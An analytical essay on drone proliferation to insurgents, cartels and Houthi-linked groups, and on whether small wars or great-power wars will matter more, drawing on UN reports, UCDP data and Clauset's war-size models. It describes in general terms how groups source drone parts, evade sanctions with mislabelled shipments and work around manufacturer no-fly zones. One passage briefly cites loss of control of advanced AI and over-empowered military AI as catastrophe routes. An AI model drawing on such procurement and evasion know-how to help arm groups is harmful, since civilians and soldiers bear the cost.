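Iran has provided aircraft and expertise. Hezbollah's 2004 drone flight over Israel probably used a version of an Iranian model, and Iranian officials have openly acknowledged sharing drone technology with the group. Moreland (2025), in *Rogues with Robots*, calls Iran a particularly generous benefactor and lists Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis among the recipients. In 2024 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the range of one Iranian-supplied Houthi drone at 2,500 kilometres. No armed group without a state sponsor is known to have a drone with comparable range.

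A group that receives this kind of help can pass it on. Al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, has stayed in contact with the Houthis to get weapons and expertise, according to the UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026). Houthi trainers probably helped it improve the range and accuracy of its rockets. The Houthis are Shia and al-Shabaab is Sunni, but practical interests can outweigh religious differences. So far, however, the reported increase in al-Shabaab's drone use has been in surveillance.

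The clearest example of drone skills spreading within an armed network comes from Nigeria. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-sixth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025) states that 13 Islamic State trainers from the Middle East had reached the Lake Chad basin by late 2024. They helped Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) acquire, assemble and use drones. In late December 2024, ISWAP carried out its first armed drone attack, a rudimentary one using grenades, on military sites in two Nigerian states.

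ISWAP made seven drone attacks between January and October 2025, compared with one in all of 2024. But it made more than 500 attacks of all kinds in those ten months, so drones featured in fewer than 1.5 per cent of them. The trainers may have helped the group move from scouting with drones to bombing with them. A shortage of aircraft could be one reason drone attacks remained rare. ISWAP was buying parts through ordinary commercial channels and reassembling them, and it expected a delivery of 25 drones from parties in Sudan in September 2025.

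The UN experts rely on what governments tell them, and a government losing soldiers to insurgents has some reason to blame foreign trainers. The timing fits the claim that trainers helped ISWAP arm its drones, but the group was already flying scouting drones and might have learned to arm them without help.

Governments also fear that the FLA's more sophisticated methods, which it reportedly learned partly from Ukrainians, will spread to JNIM and Islamic State's Sahel branch. If ties between groups matter as much as Chávez and Swed found, JNIM should learn these methods first, because it fights alongside the FLA. Islamic State's branch would have to learn by watching, capturing equipment or hiring someone who knows the methods.

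### Cartels and Ukraine's foreign legion

In early summer 2025, Mexico's National Intelligence Center warned that Mexican volunteers had joined Ukraine's International Legion specifically to learn to fly FPV drones. Ukraine's security service and military intelligence began a joint investigation, which soon extended to Colombians, according to Defense News' *Drug cartel operatives snuck into Ukraine for drone training* (2025). An investigation doesn't establish that cartels sent anyone, despite the article's headline.

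Ukraine screens its volunteers, but some alleged criminals have got through, including a member of the Brazilian gang Red Command, according to Forces News' *Foreign volunteers who fought for Ukraine being courted*. Cartels may not need to send their own people. *Cárteles reclutan a colombianos excombatientes en Ucrania expertos en drones* (Ocaño, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that they are recruiting Colombians who have already fought in Ukraine. The Post's sources, an American official and others with direct knowledge, described both large payments and coercion (unomasuno's *Cárteles mexicanos entrenan drones con veteranos colombianos de la guerra en Ucrania*).

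Recruiting veterans is easier for cartels than planting members in a foreign army, because they don't have to get anyone past screening or risk losing a trainee at the front. Thousands of Latin Americans have volunteered to fight for Ukraine. If 3,000 came home and one in a hundred became a drone instructor for a cartel, that would be 30 instructors, more than twice as many as Islamic State reportedly sent to Lake Chad.

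Recorded drone attacks by cartels had already risen steeply by 2021, before Ukraine's International Legion existed, so cartels must have learned to drop bombs from quadcopters on their own or from someone else. Ukraine is a more plausible source for the Jalisco cartel's later move to FPV drones, which are harder to fly.

### Scale, speed and range

Some of the improvements that armies in Ukraine have made to drones matter much more to armed groups than others. An improvement is more likely to matter if it gives a group more scale, speed or range at a price the group can afford, and requires little training.

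FPV drones are the easiest for armed groups to adopt. They are too fast for soldiers to outrun, and their parts are cheap. Flying them takes practice, but hobbyists have been teaching one another online for years. Armies in Ukraine have also sped up their decisions by sending targets from a drone's camera straight to artillery crews. An insurgent group with no artillery and only a few drones gains much less from this.

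Large-scale drone use is harder for armed groups to copy. Ukraine's millions of drones depend on state money, many workshops and steady imports. Islamic State kept up its bombing campaign while it had cities and a supply network, and most groups have neither. These groups could still save up drones for one large attack or a short series of attacks. The FLA's raid on Gao was roughly like this. Governments that look only at a group's average monthly drone use could miss this danger.

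Long-range drones have become cheaper too. One Ukrainian company makes a drone that has a plywood fuselage, can fly 750 kilometres and costs about $15,000 to $26,000. But few insurgents have much use for one, because the soldiers and officials they want to attack are nearby. Long-range drones suit groups with a distant enemy and either plenty of money or a sponsor, such as the Houthis, who have all three.

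Features that make a drone easier to use can also make it more expensive. Terminal guidance, for example, makes the pilot's job easier, but it adds a computer and software that somebody has to buy, install and maintain.

### Why autonomy may spread differently

A trainer can teach only so many pilots at once, and a group loses a pilot's skill when that pilot leaves. Autonomous software is hard to develop but easy to copy, so a group that built a reliable system could share it with its allies the same day. Autonomy might therefore spread slowly for years, then very fast once a reliable system exists.

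A group that copied the files would still have a lot of work to do, because software set up for one camera and airframe may work badly on another, and groups that buy whatever parts they can find end up with a mixed collection of drones. Price isn't the main obstacle, since the computer in the Russian drone from Zaporizhzhia costs only a few hundred dollars.

Training data are a bigger problem. A detector trained to recognise Russian armour in Ukrainian fields would do poorly against Malian army pickups in the desert. The group would need pictures of its own targets, somewhere to test the software, and spare drones to replace those that crash during testing. An insurgent engineer with five drones gets very few chances to learn from failures, whereas Ukrainian manufacturers get constant reports from the front and can fix what went wrong.

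Kempkey and colleagues found in August 2026 that skills had spread but AI knowledge had not. They stress knowledge that people get only by fighting, such as how a weapon performs when the enemy is trying to stop it and how it fits into a group's existing tactics, and software contains little of this knowledge.

They also tried to judge what such transfers would do to the worst kinds of terrorism, using a simple model:

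expected harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × harm per success

In the near term, they expect transfers to raise the share of attempts that succeed, but think the number of attempts is unlikely to increase. They predict only the direction of change, so a rise in the success rate from 10 to 11 per cent would fit their forecast even though it would raise expected harm by only a tenth. The larger effects they worry about depend on armed groups getting access to much more capable AI, perhaps through models that anyone can download, and they don't predict when that will happen.

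In June 2025, Kallenborn and Sullivan warned that non-state actors could increasingly launch massed drones that use AI. In February 2026, UN experts reported that terrorist groups were using AI mainly for propaganda, and they saw no step change in what the groups could do. These views are compatible because Kallenborn and Sullivan were writing about what is becoming possible, while the UN experts were writing about what governments had observed.

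The easiest route to autonomy may be through consumer drones, which can already follow a cyclist and steer around trees, rather than through military software. If Hammes is right that insurgents adopt technology once it is ordinary, they will get more autonomy each time they replace their quadcopters, without training a detector or writing any code. Features designed for filming wouldn't reliably pick out soldiers, but they would reduce the skill a pilot needs.

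### Controls on parts and aircraft

Drone parts are hard to keep from armed groups because most of them also have civilian uses. In 2022 Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, examined four Iranian drones recovered in Ukraine. It documented 495 components from more than 70 manufacturers. American companies had made 82 per cent of the components, even though Iran had been under American sanctions for decades. If controls couldn't keep ordinary electronics from a state that builds drones in large numbers, they are unlikely to stop an armed group from buying a small number of motors.

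Limits are more likely to work on parts that few companies make and few hobbyists need, such as small jet engines, though even these sometimes get through. In August 2024, Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis stopped a Houthi-bound boat carrying small turbojet engines from a European manufacturer and hundreds of commercial drones, but nobody knows how many other boats arrived.

Tracing shipments can reveal who keeps buying for a group. Investigators start from the serial numbers on wreckage or seized goods and work back through the sellers. In October 2024 the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for helping the Houthis obtain or transport weapons parts. But the process is slow. The United States sanctioned Islamic State's front company in 2018, two years after the purchases and a year after the group had lost Mosul. Smugglers also use false labels. On the boat that Yemeni forces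 stopped, investigators found gas tanks, apparently for drone fuel cells, labeled as oxygen cylinders.

Manufacturers can program their drones not to fly in certain places. DJI added no-fly zones over much of Iraq and Syria in 2017. Islamic State's drone flights over Mosul fell that year, but the group was also losing the city and facing new counter-drone equipment, so it's hard to tell whether the zones helped. Some users get around such limits, and the limits don't apply to drones that groups assemble from parts, including many FPV drones. A zone wide enough to cover a war also stops aid workers, journalists and soldiers from flying the same model there. Companies can also loosen the limits, as DJI did in January 2025 when it replaced its mandatory zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

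All these controls work better against a large, regular buyer than a small, occasional one. They could therefore make it harder for a group to move from a few attacks a month to a few hundred, even if they can't prevent the first attack.

### Rules on autonomous weapons

Many governments don't want binding limits on weapons whose uses they don't yet fully understand. Moreland adds that they justify this partly on the grounds that armed groups would ignore the rules. International humanitarian law already binds armed groups in civil wars, whether or not they have signed anything, but it is very hard to enforce against them.

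A treaty on autonomous weapons could reduce the number of finished systems that armed groups can buy or capture, even if the groups ignored it. Armed groups didn't sign the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, yet the treaty greatly reduced the production and trade that had supplied them. Many groups then made their own mines, so such a ban works best on weapons that are hard to make at home. A treaty on autonomous weapons also couldn't recall software that had already leaked.

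No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, although governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An expert group has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, but it works by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for additional talks in New York, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, and the expert group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026.

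A treaty could also forbid states from giving autonomous drones to armed groups. If the sponsor joined the treaty and complied with it, the ban would matter most for groups such as the Houthis, which depend on a sponsor for their best weapons.

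## Whether small wars or wars between major powers will matter more

Armed groups are likely to keep getting better drones, but that alone wouldn't make their wars matter more than a war between major powers. Small wars are already the most common kind. It is much less clear whether they also kill the most people, account for the most military spending or do the most to change the international order.

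### Counting conflicts

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish project that records organised violence worldwide, calls a conflict state-based if a government is fighting on at least one side. It counted 61 such conflicts in 2024, then the most since its records began in 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2025). It counted 65 in 2025, eight of them between states (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). In the other 57, or 88 per cent, governments were fighting rebels (Bartlett, *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*, 2026). *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) counts another 75 conflicts in which no government took part, such as fights between drug cartels.

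Recent data give less support to the idea that war between states is dying out. UCDP counted two interstate conflicts in 2023, four in 2024 and eight in 2025, the most it has recorded. Siri Aas Rustad of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, whose report uses the same data, says in a press release that civil wars dominated for decades but direct confrontations between states are now making a "dangerous resurgence".

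But none of the eight interstate conflicts set the United States, China or Russia directly against one another. Two were asymmetric by any ordinary standard, with Israel fighting the Houthis in one and the United States and Britain fighting them in the other. The Houthis were presumably classed as a state because they control much of Yemen.

The totals also depend on how researchers divide up the fighting. The 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries, with five each in Myanmar and Israel. UCDP revises old figures too. Rustad says 65 is six more than in any earlier year, which implies that UCDP has since lowered its 2024 count from 61 to 59 or fewer.

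Drones could be adding to the number of small wars. Schwartz and colleagues argue that cheap drones may encourage people to rebel, because a rebellion looks more feasible when both sides have some air power. They also say drones can make an uprising harder to organise, and give China's use of drones to watch the Uyghurs as an example. The number of conflicts has risen while drones have spread, but Schwartz and colleagues don't identify a war that would not have started without drones.

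### Who died in 2025

| Type of violence in 2025 | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| War between Russia and Ukraine | 1 conflict | 94,700 |
| All other state-based conflicts | 64 conflicts | About 59,000 |
| Fighting between non-state groups | 75 conflicts | About 14,500 |
| Deliberate killing of civilians | 55 governments and groups | About 76,500 |

The war in Ukraine caused 62 per cent of the deaths in state-based fighting in 2025. The other 64 conflicts killed about 920 people each on average, roughly a hundredth of the toll in Ukraine. Without Ukraine, 2025 would look like a year of many small wars and a few medium-sized ones. Bartlett puts the next two deadliest conflicts at 14,400 deaths for Israel's war with Hamas and 12,200 for the fighting between Sudan's army and the RSF.

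War between states caused most of the battle deaths in 2025, but internal wars and other violence within states probably caused most deaths once massacres are included. UCDP records the deliberate killing of civilians separately from battle deaths, and in 2025 most of it happened in Sudan, where the RSF killed tens of thousands of people after capturing El Fasher. Ukraine accounted for only 39 per cent of all 244,600 deaths from organised violence. The other seven interstate conflicts would have to account for about 27,600 deaths to bring the interstate share above half. That is very unlikely, because state-based fighting outside Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan killed only about 32,000 people, and those deaths were also spread over more than 50 internal conflicts.

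The deadliest war in a given year is sometimes an internal one. *Organized violence 1989–2022, and the return of conflict between states* gives about 101,000 battle deaths for Ethiopia's internal war in 2022 and 81,500 for Ukraine. Together, the two wars accounted for 89 per cent of the world total. Ethiopia's war gives little support to the forecast about low-intensity war, though, because large armies fought it.

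These figures will change. When UCDP published its data for 2022, it counted 84,000 battle deaths in 2021. Rustad now ranks 2021 as deadlier than 2025, which had about 153,000 battle deaths, so the figure for 2021 must have risen by more than 80 per cent. Therése Pettersson, who leads the project, told Arizona Public Radio (2026) that researchers usually believe a warring party about its own losses but not about its enemy's. She also said that figures for intense wars like those in Sudan and Ukraine usually change over time.

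Small drones have probably killed far more people in the war between Russia and Ukraine than in all the world's insurgencies and gang wars combined. This comparison is rough because UCDP's published totals don't show which weapons killed people. Bartlett reports 77,700 deaths on the Russian side in 2025. If drones caused only half of those deaths, a lower share than any of the usual estimates for casualties, they killed nearly 39,000 people on that side in a year. By comparison, drones of all sizes killed just over 1,000 civilians in Sudan in the first five months of 2026, and cartel drones killed 77 people in Mexico in five years.

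Deaths in fighting between non-state groups were the lowest since 2013, partly because Mexican cartels killed fewer of one another's members, even though cartel drone attacks had been spreading to more of the country. Drone attacks can therefore increase without making a conflict deadlier.

### Why a few wars cause most of the deaths

War sizes are heavy-tailed, meaning that most wars are fairly small but a few are large enough to account for much of the total deaths. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Half of them killed fewer than about 8,000 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

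Aaron Clauset, an American computer scientist, found that the larger wars fit a power law. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the chance that a war reaches size *x* is roughly

(*x* / 7,061)^(−0.53)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore cuts the number of wars at least that large to about 30 per cent. There were 51 wars above the threshold, so the formula predicts about 15 with more than 70,000 battle deaths, four or five with more than 700,000, and one with more than 7 million. Unlike human heights, which never reach ten times the average, war sizes have already reached a thousand times the typical case.

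Clauset calculates a 43 per cent chance per century of another war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, assuming the underlying risk hasn't changed since 1823. That is a little under 0.6 per cent a year.

The drop in the frequency of large wars after 1940 could be luck, although many people think the risk has fallen. Nineteen wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began between 1823 and 1939, or one every six years, compared with five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 13 years. When Clauset simulated history with a constant risk, 62 per cent of the runs contained a calm period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The calm would have to last about another century before statistics alone could distinguish it from luck.

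This weakens the argument that decades without a war between major powers prove that nuclear deterrence works, but it doesn't prove that deterrence fails. Deterrence is supposed to prevent the largest wars, which have been too rare for this kind of test to detect a moderate fall in their risk. The 43 per cent figure is also sensitive to the choice of curve, since other heavy-tailed curves fit the smaller wars about as well but give different estimates for the largest ones.

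### Expected deaths

A made-up example shows how rare wars can matter more than common ones. Suppose there are 60 small wars, each killing 2,000 people a year, for a total of 120,000. Suppose there is also a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a war between major powers that kills 50 million. The expected number of deaths from the large war is

0.005 × 50,000,000 = 250,000 a year

That is more than twice the toll of the small wars. The two tolls are equal when the yearly chance of the large war is 0.24 per cent (120,000 / 50,000,000).

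Using the actual figures for 2025, the break-even point would be about 0.12 per cent if only battle deaths outside Ukraine count as small-war deaths, and about 0.3 per cent if all deaths outside Ukraine count. Clauset's estimate of a little under 0.6 per cent is above both, which suggests that wars between major powers will matter more. The Second World War also killed well over 50 million people once civilians are included. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons have cut the risk to a tenth of its old level would instead conclude that small wars will matter more.

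An expected value is also a poor guide to what will probably happen. If the large war has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening each year, there is a 61 per cent chance that it won't happen in a century, and the small wars would then cause all 12 million deaths in the example. A forecaster could therefore be right to bet that small wars will kill more people this century, while a government could also be right to worry more about the large one. Much of the disagreement about which wars "matter" comes from confusing these two judgments.

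In this example, if drones made every small war 40 per cent deadlier, they would add 48,000 deaths a year. If they raised the yearly chance of the large war from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent, they would add 50,000 a year on average. Even a small effect on the risk of a major war could therefore outweigh a big effect on insurgencies, but nobody can measure a change in risk that small.

### How wars grow

Since 1946, civil wars have killed slightly more soldiers and fighters in total than interstate wars, because there were five times as many of them. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of 38 interstate wars, which averaged about 93,000 battle deaths, and 191 civil wars, which averaged about 21,000. Multiplying these gives roughly 3.5 million deaths in interstate wars and 4 million in civil wars. If the count started a few years earlier,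 it would include the Second World War, and the interstate total would be several times the civil war total.

Clauset and colleagues found that large wars mostly became large by escalating, rather than by starting big or lasting a long time. They measured escalation as the ratio of each year's battle deaths to the previous year's. With each extra year of fighting, the yearly toll had roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least doubling and a 1 per cent chance of growing at least tenfold.

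Civil wars with more than about 500 battle deaths in a year were slightly more likely to shrink than grow the following year, but interstate wars showed no such tendency. Clauset and colleagues suggest that rebels run out of people and supplies, whereas states can conscript, tax and bring in allies. The evidence on interstate wars is thin because it comes from only 18 wars, and the data end in 2008, before small drones mattered.

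If this explanation is right, foreign support could remove the limit on civil wars. Clauset and colleagues mention Afghanistan, where almost a million people died in battle between 1979 and 1992 while the United States armed the rebels. Drones let foreign states give this kind of support cheaply, as several do in Sudan. So one likely way drones could make internal wars much deadlier is by attracting sponsors, and those wars would no longer be low-intensity.

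The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who wrote *Only the Dead* (2019), thought luck could explain any apparent decline in war. He told Ohio State University's Mershon Center that the process of escalation behind the two world wars is "still there". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said researchers had studied how wars start but had hardly studied how they escalate. That gap matters here because most worries about small drone wars are about escalation.

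### Planning and spending

Defence budgets are hard to divide between small wars and large ones because the same helicopter or drone can serve in both. In 2009, with American troops fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, US Defense Secretary Robert Gates roughly estimated that 10 per cent of his proposed budget was for irregular war, 50 per cent for conventional and strategic conflict, and 40 per cent for things useful in both. The budget left out most of the cost of the two wars, which Congress funded separately, but it shows what the Pentagon was buying for the future.

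The balance has probably moved further toward large wars since then. The American defence strategy of 2018 put competition with other states ahead of terrorism. Kempkey and colleagues write that armies elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems and defences against drones after seeing the war in Ukraine. Some of that equipment will be useful against insurgents, but fear of Russia or China accounts for much of the demand. The Pentagon's $54 billion request for autonomous drone warfare is therefore poor evidence that small wars are becoming the main focus of military planning.

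Russia also has far more men fighting Ukraine (several hundred thousand) than it has in Mali (about 2,500). But most armies don't belong to major powers. Colombia plans a $1.69 billion drone defence against armed groups at home, and an army like Mali's has little reason to plan for any other kind of war. Small wars dominate planning in the countries fighting them, but those countries account for a small part of the world's military spending.

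### Effects on the international order

Small wars have changed alliances. Kempkey and colleagues describe how the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, all fighting insurgents, expelled French forces and turned to Russia. Armenia moved toward the West after Russia failed to prevent Azerbaijan's military operation in 2023.

The war in Ukraine has had larger effects. It brought Finland and Sweden into NATO and drew Russia closer to Iran, North Korea and China. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. They also cite a North Korean agreement to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Such changes can't be quantified, but it is hard to argue that any recent insurgency has changed relations between major powers as much.

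UCDP's researchers write that the record number of conflicts supports the view that the American-led order is ending. Pettersson told Bartlett that their data can't link the conflicts to any particular American policy, and that the rise in interstate conflict began before the current US administration. The wars could be a cause or a result of a weaker international order, or both.

### Small wars as a cause of catastrophe

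*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare the two kinds of war. Researchers who study advanced AI and war have concentrated on great powers, assuming that smaller conflicts matter far less as a source of catastrophe. Kempkey and colleagues test this assumption against the alternative that smaller conflicts are within a factor of ten of great-power war in importance.

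They consider three ways smaller wars could lead to catastrophe: by making war between great powers more likely, by increasing the harm from catastrophic terrorism, or by increasing the harm from losing control of advanced AI. Their argument about terrorism depends mainly on fighters taking skills out of war zones. They also suggest that armies at war might rush to deploy unreliable AI systems and give them too much authority, in places where outsiders would struggle to notice or stop a failure. They call this argument the most speculative and don't attempt a formula for it.

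For direct escalation to great-power war, they multiply four terms:

chance of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposite sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − share defused)

They don't put numbers into the formula, but invented ones show how it behaves. Suppose five wars a year start in places that great powers care about, 20 per cent draw them in on opposite sides, 5 per cent of those escalate toward a direct clash, and diplomacy defuses 90 per cent of the clashes. The result is

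5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

or 0.5 per cent a year. If diplomacy defused only 80 per cent, the risk would double. When crisis management works well, a small decline in it can matter more than a large increase in the number of wars.

A separate formula covers indirect effects, such as distrust between great powers that back rival sides. It multiplies the normal rate of great-power crises by the share that turn into war and by a factor for the instability that smaller wars create. A factor of 1 would mean smaller wars don't change the risk of great-power war. Kempkey and colleagues think the factor is above 1 but don't say by how much.

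They conclude that the usual assumption is poorly supported for great-power war and terrorism, and that people who hold it should have to defend it. But they deliberately don't estimate the risk of great-power war, so they can't compare the two. Their ratings show how confident they are that a risk will rise, but not by how much, so a risk that is almost certain to rise could still rise far too little to matter.

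Part of the comparison may be easier than the paper makes it. If at least a tenth of the risk of great-power war comes from smaller wars that spread, then smaller wars matter at least a tenth as much as great-power war for that reason alone. A share that large seems plausible, since the First World War began with a regional conflict. But most of the deaths would occur in the great-power war. The paper therefore supports paying attention to small wars, but not the forecast that small wars will themselves be the most destructive.

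Its category is also much broader than low-intensity conflict because it includes any war that isn't between great powers. The war in Ukraine therefore counts, and much of the evidence comes from there. Without that war, there is far less evidence that insurgents with quadcopters could cause a global catastrophe.

### Proxy wars that draw in major powers

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in dozens of wars, and none led to a direct war between them. Kempkey and colleagues take this record seriously but argue that it owes more to good management than to low risk. The two countries had lines of communication and hours to make decisions, recognised each other's nuclear red lines, and could keep some distance from the groups they armed.

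A record of zero escalations is weaker evidence than it sounds. If there were 50 such wars and each had a 5 per cent chance of escalating, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance that none of them did. That record also leaves out China. The Korean War began as a conflict between two Korean governments and soon had Chinese and American troops fighting each other, so at least one local war since 1945 has become a war between major powers.

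Some of the evidence that proxy wars nearly led to nuclear war is less convincing. Kempkey and colleagues cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American missile warning systems between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week. These show that nuclear war could have started by accident, but not that proxy wars were responsible. The American nuclear alert during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 is better evidence that a proxy war could lead to a nuclear one.

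Drones could raise or lower this risk. They make it easier for a state to join a war, but also easier for it to lose equipment without feeling obliged to retaliate. Autonomous drones are more worrying, because one could misidentify its target and hit a major power's ship or advisers without anyone having decided to attack them. Kempkey and colleagues also expect faster decisions and AI-generated disinformation to make crises harder to defuse, though better early warning could help.

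Proxies can also keep a conflict contained. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and the conflict became far more dangerous when Russia invaded openly in 2022. The case that Kempkey and colleagues consider most acute, a dispute between China and the Philippines in the South China Sea, has little to do with insurgents or their drones. A clash between ships there could activate the American treaty to defend the Philippines.

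### Small wars as testing grounds

Armies also use smaller wars to test weapons, and their rivals watch the results. Iranian-designed drones hit Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen before Russia launched Shaheds at Ukraine. The United States later captured a Shahed and copied it for its own LUCAS drone. Kempkey and colleagues think wars like these almost certainly speed up the development and spread of military AI. In Ukraine, for example, the Avengers system scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week.

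Kempkey and colleagues are much less sure that this makes war between great powers more likely. It could do so if governments came to believe whoever attacked first would win, or if automated weapons left them too little time to think in a crisis. But drones in Ukraine have caused heavy losses in large attacks, and a weapon that helps defenders may discourage war. They also cite the American analyst Paul Scharre, who argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was growing too slowly to count as an arms race.

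Recently, more of the lessons seem to have spread from the war in Ukraine to smaller wars, as FPV drones and the Lancet did. The next important drone is therefore more likely to come from a war like Ukraine's than from an insurgency.

### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Small wars would matter far more if an armed group could use drones to kill thousands of people at once. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, has argued that large swarms of armed, fully autonomous drones should count as weapons of mass destruction because they could do enormous harm and couldn't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Kempkey and colleagues also mention his and Philipp Bleek's concern that swarms could carry chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

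Critics reply that a group would have to build and test such a swarm in secret, and that there are simpler ways to kill large numbers of civilians. RSF fighters killed tens of thousands of people around El Fasher without needing a swarm. Critics also point out that a weak state might want such a swarm as a deterrent, much as it might want nuclear weapons, and would have a better chance than terrorists of building one.

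No armed group is known to have used even a small true swarm in combat, so the danger from terrorists looks remote for now. That danger could grow if armies mass-produced autonomous drones and lost control of some of them. But the states that made the drones would have far more of them, so mass production would also make a war between major powers deadlier.
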